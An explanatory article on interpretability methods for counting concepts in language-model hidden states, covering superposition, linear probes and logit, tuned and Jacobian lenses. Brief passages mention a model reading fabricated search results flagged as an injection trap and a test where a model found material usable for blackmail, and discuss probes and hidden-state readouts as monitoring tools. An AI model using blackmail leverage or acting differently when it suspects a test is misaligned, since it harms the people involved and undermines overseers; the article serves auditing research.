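# Counting the concepts active in a language model: probes, token readouts and the problem of redundancy

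## What it means to count the concepts in a hidden state

Counting the concepts active in a language model means estimating how many separate concepts the model's internal state represents at one moment of its computation. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works with long lists of numbers, and researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, have found ways to turn those numbers into words. When a model has just processed the word "shark", these methods may produce "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "swimming". The four words might stand for four concepts or for one concept close to all four words, and we can't tell which from the list alone.

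### From text to hidden states

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical ranges of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens for a vocabulary and 768 to 8,192 numbers for a vector.

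The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and from information at earlier token positions, then adds the update to the vector. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, also called an activation.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the residual stream at the first layer as encoding little more than the identity of the current token. At the last layer, it encodes the model's prediction, which the layers in between compute. A fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, turns that final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine which token comes next. A hidden state from the middle of the model, taken just after "shark",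 can carry information about animals and the sea, as well as a lot of bookkeeping, such as the word's part of speech and the length of the line so far.

### Concepts as directions

To speak of concepts "in" a list of numbers, one needs an assumption about how they are stored. Most of the field relies on the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as a sum:

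h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here h is the hidden state, each a is a direction that stands for one content, and each z is the strength of that content in the current text. For the shark state, the strength on an "animal" direction would be high and the strength on a "legal contract" direction would be zero. Garg and colleagues separate the claim that h is a weighted sum of these directions from the claim that an inner product can recover each strength. An inner product multiplies the hidden state entry by entry with a chosen vector and adds up the results. The hidden state can be such a sum even when inner products fail to recover the strengths.

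Experiments support treating many concepts as single directions in the hidden state. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) cites work on several publicly released chat models in which one direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off. But some concepts need more than one direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which days of the week lie on a circle in two dimensions and a running count of characters follows a curve. Representing a curve takes several directions, so counting directions can give a number greater than one even when the model tracks a single quantity.

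### More directions than dimensions

A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for at most 4,000 directions that are all perpendicular to one another. If every concept needed its own perpendicular direction, the model could represent only 4,000 concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed that small trained networks can represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which they called superposition. They added that it was unclear how much would generalise to real networks.

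A space can hold far more directions if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. The overlap of two directions is the inner product of unit vectors along them, so perpendicular directions score 0 and identical ones score 1. If we allow overlaps up to some small value ε, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with ε² times the dimension. Levine uses this classical result to explain how a few thousand dimensions could represent millions of concepts.

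Concepts whose directions overlap interfere with one another. Levine's illustration places five directions in a flat plane, spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31. If two neighbouring concepts are both active at strength 1, a reading along either direction returns 1.31. If only one is active, a reading along the other's direction still returns 0.31. These errors stay tolerable as long as few concepts are active at once. Garg and colleagues found that, for readings by inner product, the number of dimensions required grows roughly with the square of the number of concepts active together, but only with the logarithm of the total number of concepts. Doubling the total therefore requires few extra dimensions, while doubling the number active at once requires about four times as many dimensions.

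"Capacity" can refer to the number of concepts a layer could represent across all possible texts (its repertoire), the number a hidden state holds at a single position, or something else. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that go by the name. The repertoire may be extremely large, but the counts discussed here are for a single position.

Trained models show the expected geometry, with exceptions. Guha measured overlaps between the vectors that dozens of open models assign to their input tokens. In one group, mostly models with more dimensions, the overlap between unrelated tokens stays below about 0.1. In another group, the average pair overlaps substantially, so one can't assume that every model's token vectors are nearly perpendicular. Even in the first group, some tokens lie close together, especially variants of one word such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats".

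### One state, many decompositions

A set with more directions than the space has dimensions is overcomplete. With such a set, one can write the same vector as a sum in many different ways, and two dimensions are enough to see it. Let the direction for "fish" be (1, 0), the direction for "ocean" (0, 1), and the direction for "shark" (0.6, 0.8), which leans towards both. Now take the hidden state (0.6, 0.8). Each of these sums reproduces it exactly:

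- 1 × shark
- 0.6 × fish + 0.8 × ocean
- 0.5 × shark + 0.3 × fish + 0.4 × ocean

The state has not changed, but the number of active directions is one, two or three.

One remedy is to use as few directions as possible, but the count still depends on which directions are available. For the same state, the count is one if the set includes "shark" and two if it doesn't.

Something similar happens with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a large set of directions from a model's hidden states so that a few directions can approximately rebuild each state. In a survey, Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Leask and colleagues redescribed 49,152 learned directions using a second set of 2,304. A typical direction from the large set was a mixture of about four from the small one. The mixtures captured only about 55 percent of the variance, so the translation is rough, but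 one active item in the first set would count as several in the second. Scoring rules can also favour more directions than the data needs. The survey also covers a simulation by Makelov and colleagues in which the data had exactly two underlying features. A set of 1,000 random directions scored better than the best set of two on a standard measure that rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity.

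Under certain conditions, there is still a right set of directions, and hence a right count. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compare a set of directions to a vocabulary. Someone who always sees trees beside sidewalks might coin the word "sidewalktree", which saves a dictionary entry and a word in each description. But to describe a tree standing alone, they would need to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which loses both savings. Peng and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that every hidden state is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a well-spread set and that the contents occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Then no other set can describe all the states exactly with fewer directions per state, and any smaller set needs at least 2K directions for some state.

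The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. If two contents always occur together, no method that learns from those data can separate them, and texts about sharks do tend to be about the sea. Experiments partly support the theorem. In tests on two text-embedding models, about 70 percent of the features that Peng and colleagues found with some 4,000 directions had matches in every larger set they trained, up to about 131,000 directions. More importantly for a count of words, the theorem does not cover a set taken straight from the vocabulary, which contains "cat", "Cat" and "cats" whether or not the model treats them as separate contents.

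### Three things the number can mean

"The number of active concepts" can mean the number of tokens that rank high in a readout, the number of directions needed to rebuild the hidden state, or the number of ideas that can vary independently. These three counts can all differ for the shark state.

A lens is a method that decodes an intermediate hidden state into a readout, a set of scores over output tokens. In the two-dimensional example, the inner products with the state are 1 for "shark", 0.8 for "ocean" and 0.6 for "fish". All three look active, although one direction accounts for the entire state. The problem is worse with real vocabularies, which also contain word fragments and translations. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) lists both among the redundant or ambiguous entries in such readouts. The count also depends on the cutoff, since a list that stops at the tenth token always has ten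 entries.

Reconstruction is stricter. It approximates the hidden state with a weighted sum of a few directions, and includes a direction only if it explains something the others leave over. In the example, once "shark" has accounted for the state, "fish" and "ocean" add nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore describe the result as typically less redundant than a list of top scores. Some redundancy can remain, however. If no available direction matches the state exactly, "shark" leaves a remainder, and "whale" and "swimming" may each explain a little of it. The count then rises to three, even though the model has represented only a shark.

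An idea here is a content that the model can hold, change or drop as a unit, however many tokens express it. A facet is a token or direction that expresses part of an idea and does not vary independently of it. Suppose a hidden state from a passage about a shark yields the tokens "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "swimming". If all four disappear when the text turns to a camel, that suggests they are facets of one idea. If "ocean" fades but "fish" stays when the shark is moved to an aquarium, the setting was a separate idea. A passage about a whale-watching trip that ends in a fish restaurant could produce the same four tokens from two ideas. A single vector cannot distinguish these cases, because it does not show which contents vary independently. Finding that out requires comparing many hidden states, or altering one and observing the consequences.

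Shi and colleagues draw a related distinction between grades of evidence. Decoding a content from a hidden state does not establish which direction the model stores it on, and identifying that direction does not establish that the model's behaviour depends on it. A long readout is evidence only that the contents can be decoded. It can also undercount, because an active idea with no single-token name may add no word to the list.

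### Why the number matters

Gurnee and colleagues measured about 25 active directions at a time in Anthropic's language model, Claude, each corresponding to one vocabulary token. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) objected that extracting contents through output tokens may inflate the count, since several tokens can represent facets of one object or scene.

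Gurnee and colleagues caution that the figure counts directions, not necessarily ideas. Elsewhere in the same paper, though, they write of "tens of concepts", and this looser wording is the one that spread. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No Space Like J-Space*, reported the number as "~25 concepts", while noting Dehaene's caveat.

The difference matters in practice to anyone who reads hidden states to learn what a model is reasoning about without saying so. When a Claude model read fabricated search results, the readout included "fake", "injection", "false", "fraud" and "poison". These words may all express a single assessment, that the search results are a trap, so an auditor who treats them as five findings that corroborate one another would overrate the evidence. Grouping too many words under one concept is no safer. In a test where a model came across material it could use for blackmail, the readouts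 contained both "leverage" and "fictional". An auditor would want to count these separately, because noticing an opportunity and suspecting that the scene is staged could push the model's behaviour in opposite directions.

Claims about capacity depend on the number even more directly. Dehaene and Naccache compare the 25 with human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. If the 25 were separate ideas, that would be six to eight times the human figure. But when the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. Six is somewhat more than a person holds and one or two is less, so whether the model holds more or less than a person depends on whether a "moment" in the model means the whole band of middle layers or one layer.

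## Testing for a concept chosen in advance

An auditor who wants to know whether a model is representing fraud can test for that one concept without an inventory of everything in the model's hidden state. The test uses a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one chosen concept from hidden states. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

The method comes from research on image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points inside a network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into classes, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99 percent of validation images. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31 percent at the last layer they tested. Later layers can't hold more information about a photograph than its pixels do, so the probes measured how easily a simple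 classifier could read the class at each depth. A probe on a language model likewise measures how easily a simple classifier can read a concept at a given layer.

### Training a probe

Suppose the concept is fraud. The researcher collects passages that involve fraud and passages that don't, runs the model on each, and records the hidden state at a chosen layer. The state can come from a single token, often the last, or from an average over several tokens. The researcher then fits a direction that separates the two groups and tests it on passages not used for fitting.

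*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) applied this method to detecting harmful requests in four open models. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. He averaged the hidden states of each prompt's last eight tokens. Each round of testing held out a whole type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising familiar phrasing. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the remaining prompts, because using the test prompts as well would have inflated the results. In one model, the chosen layer ranged from 27 to 45 depending on which prompts were held out.

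A probe is valid only at the layer whose data it was trained on. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports that a concept's direction at one layer has a cosine (the overlap described earlier) of 0.88 to 0.90 with its direction at the next, and that this drift accumulates over about ten layers. Directions built from randomly chosen texts drift at the same rate, so the drift comes from the residual stream rather than the concept.

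### Two ways to find the direction

A logistic probe turns the hidden state h into a probability that the concept is present:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a vector of weights, w·h is its inner product with the hidden state, and b is an offset. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the sum of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the examples, where y is 1 if the label is "fraud" and 0 if it isn't. The probability p exceeds one half when w·h + b exceeds zero.

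The other common probe needs no optimisation. It takes the average hidden state of the examples with the concept, μ₊, and subtracts the average of those without it, μ₋:

v = μ₊ − μ₋, with score v·h

Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions for the same data. Suppose fraud adds (1, 0) to the hidden state, legal jargon adds (0.6, 0.8), and jargon appears in half of the fraud texts and half of the other texts. The difference of means is (1, 0), because jargon shifts both averages equally. With no noise and no penalty on large weights, logistic regression converges to the direction (0.8, −0.6), along which jargon does not change the score. This direction is better for detecting fraud, but it differs from the direction that fraud adds to the hidden state.

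Marks and Tegmark (2023) raised this problem in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how models represent true and false statements. For new data that resemble the training data, they correct the difference-of-means score to v·(Σ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states within the two groups. This tilts the decision boundary as logistic regression does, but keeps v as the estimate of the concept's direction. In LLaMA-2-13B, the two kinds of probe classified about equally well, but adding the difference-of-means direction to hidden states had a much larger effect on which statements the model labelled true than adding the logistic regression direction.

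A probe can also classify well before its direction is stable. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as admitting an error and hiding it, and took the difference of means for each pair. They scored each direction by AUC, the chance that a random story with the concept outscores a random story without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With eight stories per side, the median AUC on unseen stories was 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but two directions built from separate sets of that size had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the cosine rose above 0.9. Counting concepts requires comparing directions, so it takes more data than building a working detector.

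### Checking what the probe has learned

One possible explanation for a probe's high accuracy is that the probe is flexible enough to learn almost any labelling of its inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and training the same kind of probe on those labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. On hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy and scored 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5. Its accuracy was no evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech, because it did nearly as well on random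 labels.

However, low selectivity doesn't show that the concept is absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that hidden states contain nothing useful for a control task. Hidden states carry word identity, so a probe can use it to predict a random label that always goes with the same word.

Recent studies design the control around the specific shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state copied from a chain of reasoning will help the model solve a task. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat it, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not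 explain their performance.

Testing with random labels can't show whether a probe has learned a real pattern other than the intended one, so researchers compare the probe with a classifier that has access only to the text. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious from harmless requests with over 98 percent accuracy. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 84 to 100 percent on the same data. Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content while keeping the sentence form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified between 63 and 92 percent of these harmless requests as malicious. Rewording the harmless requests restored most of the accuracy, which suggests that the probes had been detecting a style of instruction. The malicious and harmless examples came from different collections,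 so they differed in many aspects of style that the probes could use to separate them.

XSTest removes much of that advantage, and Tsatsos found that the probes still reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on it, against 0.728 for the best text classifier. The margin was smaller on prompts from a different benchmark, OR-Bench, where the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier 0.640. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of benign prompts that merely sounded dangerous.

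Asking writers to avoid a concept's name doesn't solve the problem. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) re-examines evidence that models represent emotion concepts. That evidence came from stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion. But a story about a desperate man can leave out "desperate" and still mention arrest, unemployment and a wife who has left. Averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore context, reproduced the evidence that emotions can be decoded. The stories collected by Scherbakov and colleagues have the same weakness, since word counts alone separated them with a median AUC of 0.986. However, when the researchers replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten concepts with neutral nouns, eight of the ten directions kept a cosine of at least 0.94 with the originals. This similarity is better evidence than their accuracy that the eight directions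 reflect more than a few telltale words.

The hardest test for a probe is a kind of data it wasn't trained on. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about which of two numbers is larger, and in the two larger LLaMA-2 models these probes were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Wang and colleagues' probes did much worse. One was 99.4 percent accurate on the kind of data it was trained on but detected none of the malicious prompts in another collection.

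How well a probe works on new data seems to depend on how the data differs. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that a change of register leaves the truth direction largely intact, while moving between two sets of exam questions can break it. A probe can also fail on new data even though the information is still present in the model. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes for the correctness of a model's answers work well when trained and tested within each dataset, but transfer poorly between datasets.

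Thresholds transfer to new datasets less well than rankings do. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the same threshold caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. This is a problem for counting active probes, because a probe counts as active when its score is above a threshold.

### Why ten active probes need not mean ten concepts

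Suppose now that every probe has passed these checks. Call a probe active when its score exceeds the threshold. Let d₁ and d₂ be two probe directions of length 1, with cosine r, and let the hidden state be a·d₁, so that it has size a along the first direction and contains nothing else. The second probe's score is

(a·d₁)·d₂ = a × r

A state of size 10 along the fraud direction scores 10 on the fraud probe. If the deception direction has a cosine of 0.8 with fraud, secrecy 0.6 and cookery 0.1, the state scores 8, 6 and 1 on those probes. With a threshold of 5, three probes are active, although the state contains only one direction. Seven more probes for swindling, forgery and similar concepts, each with a cosine above 0.5 to fraud, would raise the count to ten.

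Raising the threshold to 9 would leave only fraud, but it would also miss a passage in which fraud is present at strength 8. The same problem arises with real scores. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror for which a model's "person" scores are fairly high in the same region as its "animal" scores. The paper also reports that, even at the best layers, only about 40 percent of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above a threshold that 98 percent of the tokens without the concept fall below. Using only the highest-scoring tokens made detection more reliable, because most samples with a concept contain at least one. That helps to establish that fraud comes up somewhere in a document, but it doesn't help to count the concepts active at a single token position, where a concept may be present with an unremarkable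 score.

The overlaps in this example are realistic. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.943 between the directions for warmth and empathy. Warmth's cosine was 0.887 with emotional availability and 0.850 with care, against a median of 0.163 across all the other concepts. A state of size 10 along warmth alone would therefore score 9.4 for empathy, 8.9 for emotional availability and 8.5 for care. Concepts that matter to an auditor overlap too. A family of 45 directions that includes cover-ups, corporate secrecy and avoiding oversight had an average cosine of 0.48, compared with about 0.07 for random sets of the same size.

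The 1,036 directions on the list behaved like about ten perpendicular ones by a measure of how evenly their variation is spread. Ten isn't a count of the concepts on the list, because describing 90 percent of the variation took 46 perpendicular directions, and even the closest neighbours differed by more than twice the estimated measurement error. Warmth and empathy are different directions in the model, but a state along either one activates both probes.

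Noise in two estimated directions can also make their measured cosine too low. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* reports a reliability of about 0.70 for its vectors, which limits how high the measured cosine can be for any of them.

If the overlap is known, one can try to subtract it. Let the state be a·d₁ + b·d₂, with scores s₁ and s₂. Then s₁ = a + r·b and s₂ = r·a + b, and solving for the second concept gives

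b = (s₂ − r·s₁) / (1 − r²)

For fraud and deception, with scores of 10 and 8 and a cosine of 0.8, b is (8 − 8)/0.36 = 0, so the deception score comes entirely from its overlap with fraud. If the deception score were 11, b would be 8.3 and a would be 3.3, and both concepts would be present. The correction becomes more sensitive to errors in the scores as r approaches 1. For warmth and empathy, 1 − r² is about 0.11, so an error of 0.5 in the empathy score changes the estimated amount of empathy by 4.5. The correction also assumes that the state contains nothing else that overlaps with either probe.

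### Labels that occur together

Some of the overlap between probes comes from their training data. Texts about fraud are usually about deception and secrecy as well, and a difference of means picks up everything that distinguishes the two groups. To see how much this matters, suppose that a model stores fraud along (1, 0) and secrecy along (0, 1), so that the two don't overlap at all. Now train both probes on these 200 texts:

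| | Secrecy | No secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 90 | 10 |
| No fraud | 10 | 90 |

The average state is (1, 0.9) for the fraud texts and (0, 0.1) for the rest, so the fraud probe points along (1, 0.8). The secrecy probe likewise points along (0.8, 1). The cosine between the probes is 1.6/1.64, or about 0.98, although the model's own directions for fraud and secrecy are perpendicular. With each direction scaled to length 1, a text about a surprise party, which involves secrecy but no fraud, scores 0.62 on the fraud probe, while a text about an open fraud scores 0.78.

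If two contents are equally strong and each is present in half of the texts, the cosine is 2c/(1 + c²), where c is the correlation between their labels. With the table's correlation of 0.8, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.98. A correlation of 0.5 still gives a cosine of 0.8.

A factorial dataset removes this source of overlap by varying one concept while holding the other fixed. Here it would have 50 texts in each of the four cells. The averages for fraud and no fraud are then (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), and their difference is (1, 0). The secrecy probe likewise becomes (0, 1), and the surprise party scores zero for fraud. If two probes still overlap after this balancing, the correlation between their labels doesn't explain it. However, someone has to write the unusual texts, and the number of cells doubles with each concept, so fully crossing ten concepts takes 1,024 cells.

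Marks and Tegmark used a version of this design to separate truth from probability. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. For the same statements with "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" remains a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained on both sets of statements generalised better than probes trained only on the first.

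Matching the examples on topic is not enough to isolate a concept. Scherbakov and colleagues gave both stories in each pair the same premise and characters, yet "sorry" appeared in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. Because apology varies with admission in these stories, a difference of means will include both.

Logistic probes are less vulnerable, because they can give negative weight to content that doesn't help. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then gradually increased the correlation between pairs of labels, such as positive sentiment and science. The probes recovered the concepts about equally well until the correlation reached 0.5, and less well beyond that. The study used simple sentences and two small models, so 0.5 is a rough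 guide at best.

When balancing the data isn't practical, researchers can fit all the labels at once. *ConceptBasis* (2026) does this for images, where a direction for "airplane" built from averages also captures sky. It models each state as a sum of contributions, one for each label present, and estimates them together. On the lopsided table above, this would recover (1, 0) and (0, 1), because 20 of the texts show one concept without the other.

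### What a list of probes leaves out

Even a probe that separates a concept cleanly shows only that the information can be read from the hidden state, and the model may not use it. Alain and Bengio tested probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. The probe's error was 8 percent when it read the raw pixels and 2 percent when it read the network's random layers.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found the same gap in a trained skin-cancer classifier. They pasted a microscope lens into some melanoma test images. The classifier could not have learned to rely on this artifact, because it was absent from the training data, yet a standard probe analysis attributed up to 12 percent of the total importance to it. Showing that a model uses a concept requires an intervention, such as removing the concept's direction and checking whether the model's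 behaviour changes. Without one, a count of active probes may include concepts that play no part in the model's behaviour.

The count also depends on which concepts are on the list. Ten probes can detect at most ten concepts, however many the state contains, and adding synonyms to the list raises the total without any change in the model. If the model is representing sabotage and the list covers only fraud, the fraud probe may not respond, or it may respond because the two concepts overlap, leading the auditor to mistake sabotage for fraud. The method of Rane and colleagues is a partial safeguard because it measures how much of the variation in a layer the listed concepts leave unexplained. A large remainder suggests that concepts may be missing from the list, but it doesn't show which ones or how many. Finding unlisted concepts requires a much broader set of candidates, such as the model's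 vocabulary of output tokens.

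## Reading a hidden state as output tokens

A language model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that can serve as candidate concepts. At its last layer, the model scores every token using the unembedding matrix. A lens applies the same step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. It needs no labeled examples, so it can reveal a word such as "sabotage" even if the auditor never thought to build a probe for it.

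### One procedure, several maps

A lens works in four steps. It transforms the intermediate hidden state to look more like a final one, normalises the result, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, and ranks the tokens by score. In symbols:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(M(h)))

Here h is the hidden state, M is the transformation and U is the unembedding matrix. The function norm is the rescaling the model applies just before unembedding, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The main lenses differ only in M.

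The choice of M matters because a middle layer may store a concept along a different direction from the one the output uses. Suppose the output represents "nine" as (1, 0) and "seven" as (0, 1), while a middle layer does the reverse and later layers swap the two coordinates. A middle state of (0, 1) then represents nine, but multiplying it directly by the unembedding matrix gives "nine" a score of 0 and "seven" a score of 1. If M swaps the coordinates first, "nine" gets the score of 1.

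### The logit lens

The simplest choice is to leave the state as it is:

M(h) = h

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT* and tried it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The readouts from the middle layers were often plausible next tokens. After "model with 175", for example, they favoured "million", although the model's final prediction was a comma.

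The logit lens works partly because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so directions tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither fact guarantees that the method will work. A model could rotate its hidden states at every layer and still compute the same outputs, but its logit-lens readouts would be gibberish. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites tests in which the logit lens failed entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

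### The tuned lens

The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer:

M(h) = A·h + b

Training adjusts the matrix A and the offset b until the readout matches the model's final output distribution as closely as possible. This can correct for a change of coordinates, but it also favors a lens that predicts what later layers will compute.

Gurnee and colleagues saw this happen when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to name the colour of a planet without being told which planet. The model first had to work out "Mars" and then "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 percent of the way through the model onwards. The logit lens showed both "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. Below 58 percent, it showed only fragments such as "valea".

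A fitted map can link a hidden state to an output that the state does not cause. Suppose that whenever the state at one position contains "Mars", later layers fetch "red" from another position in the text. The two always occur together in the training data, so the best-fitting map turns "Mars" into "red". But strengthening "Mars" in that state would not produce any more "red", because "red" comes from the other position.

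In the first third of the model, the tuned lens barely used the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues found that A was close to the identity there and that the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every text.

The tuned lens is still useful for predicting the output early. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) treats trained lenses and the Jacobian lens as complementary, because a trained lens estimates the eventual output while the Jacobian lens estimates what a state represents locally. But counting the concepts in a hidden state requires knowing what the state contains now, and a good prediction of the output can hide that.

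### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the trained map with an average of derivatives:

M(h) = J·h, where J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the intermediate hidden state at token position t, and h_final(t′) is the final hidden state at position t′. The derivative describes how much each number in the final state changes when one number in the intermediate state rises very slightly. For a state of 4,000 numbers, the derivative is a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. For Sonnet 4.5 they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

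The average covers the current position and all later ones (t′ ≥ t), because a model may work something out well before it needs it. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives the example of "Michael Jordan" in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The word "basketball" is unlikely to come straight after the name but may well come later. Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to these later positions. Gurnee and colleagues tested several variants of the method and describe the results as fairly consistent.

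Averaging the Jacobian over prompts is meant to isolate the model's general tendency to say a word, because the result for a single prompt also reflects how that prompt uses the concept. For example, if the question is how many legs a web-spinning animal has, strengthening "spider" in the hidden state also raises the score of "8".

To see what averaging does, suppose that strengthening "spider" has these effects on the scores in three prompts:

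| Token | Prompt about legs | Prompt about webs | Prompt about phobias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| silk | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| fear | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

In each prompt, "spider" ranks second to another word, but it has the highest average. Averaging over a thousand prompts shrinks effects that occur only once almost to nothing. But a word associated with spiders in many contexts remains after averaging, so even a state that contains only "spider" may produce other words.

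Derivatives find the contents of a state better than regression does. Nanda suggests this is because a very small change to the state doesn't alter which further computations the later layers perform, so its effect mostly reflects what the state already contains. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) nevertheless links the two methods, using a relative of Stein's lemma. If hidden states followed a normal distribution and alone determined the final state, the averaged Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear fit. Real models meet neither condition. In the Mars example, the final state also depended on another position in the text.

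The J-lens also gives each token its own direction, called a J-lens vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the score for a token w in models with a common type of normalisation:

score(w) = (d_w · h) / r, with d_w = Jᵀ·G·u_w

Here u_w is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, G contains fixed weights from the normalisation step, and r is a positive number that depends on the hidden state. Since r is the same for every token, it affects the softmax probabilities but not the ranking. A J-lens vector therefore works like a probe that needs no labelled examples. The whole lens amounts to one probe per token, so it has the same problem of overlap that probes have.

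### Following one calculation through the layers

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while evaluating 3² − 2. They then applied the J-lens at the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". The text at that point had nothing to do with arithmetic, but the readout changed with depth as follows:

| Part of the model | Tokens in the readout | Likely meaning |
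|---|---|---|
| Early in the readable range | "arithmetic", "math" | the kind of task |
| Later | "nine" | 3² |
| Later still | "seven" | 9 − 2 |
| Final layers | "edly" | the next token to output |

The tokens "answer" and "equals" appeared as well. The logit lens also showed "nine" and then "seven", but not the earlier "arithmetic" and "math". With the tuned lens, "nine" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers.

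In repeated trials with different targets, the target almost never reached the top of the readout when the prompt didn't mention it. For arithmetic, though, mentioning the target was enough to bring it to the top on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it raised that rate only a little. The readout is good evidence that the model evaluated the expression, but weaker evidence that it did so because of the instruction.

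A longer calculation followed the same pattern. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the numbers 21, 42 and 49 all rose in the readout through the early part of the readable range, then separated at about 71 percent of the depth. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers.

Anyone counting concepts has to decide how to treat this sequence. Pooling the layers at "ook" gives seven different tokens, but two of them, "arithmetic" and "math", are near-synonyms, and "nine" and "seven" are successive steps of one calculation. Reading a single layer would give a shorter list but could miss a step.

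### Where the readouts make sense

The workspace layers are the layers in which J-lens readouts carry abstract content. In Sonnet 4.5 they run from about 38 to 92 percent of the depth. Gurnee and colleagues placed the lower boundary where the scores begin to concentrate on a few tokens and the top token begins to persist across neighbouring positions. Near the upper boundary, the top tokens start to match the model's next output. The logit lens becomes useful for intermediate steps at about 62 percent of the depth, and in the last few layers all three lenses converge on the next token.

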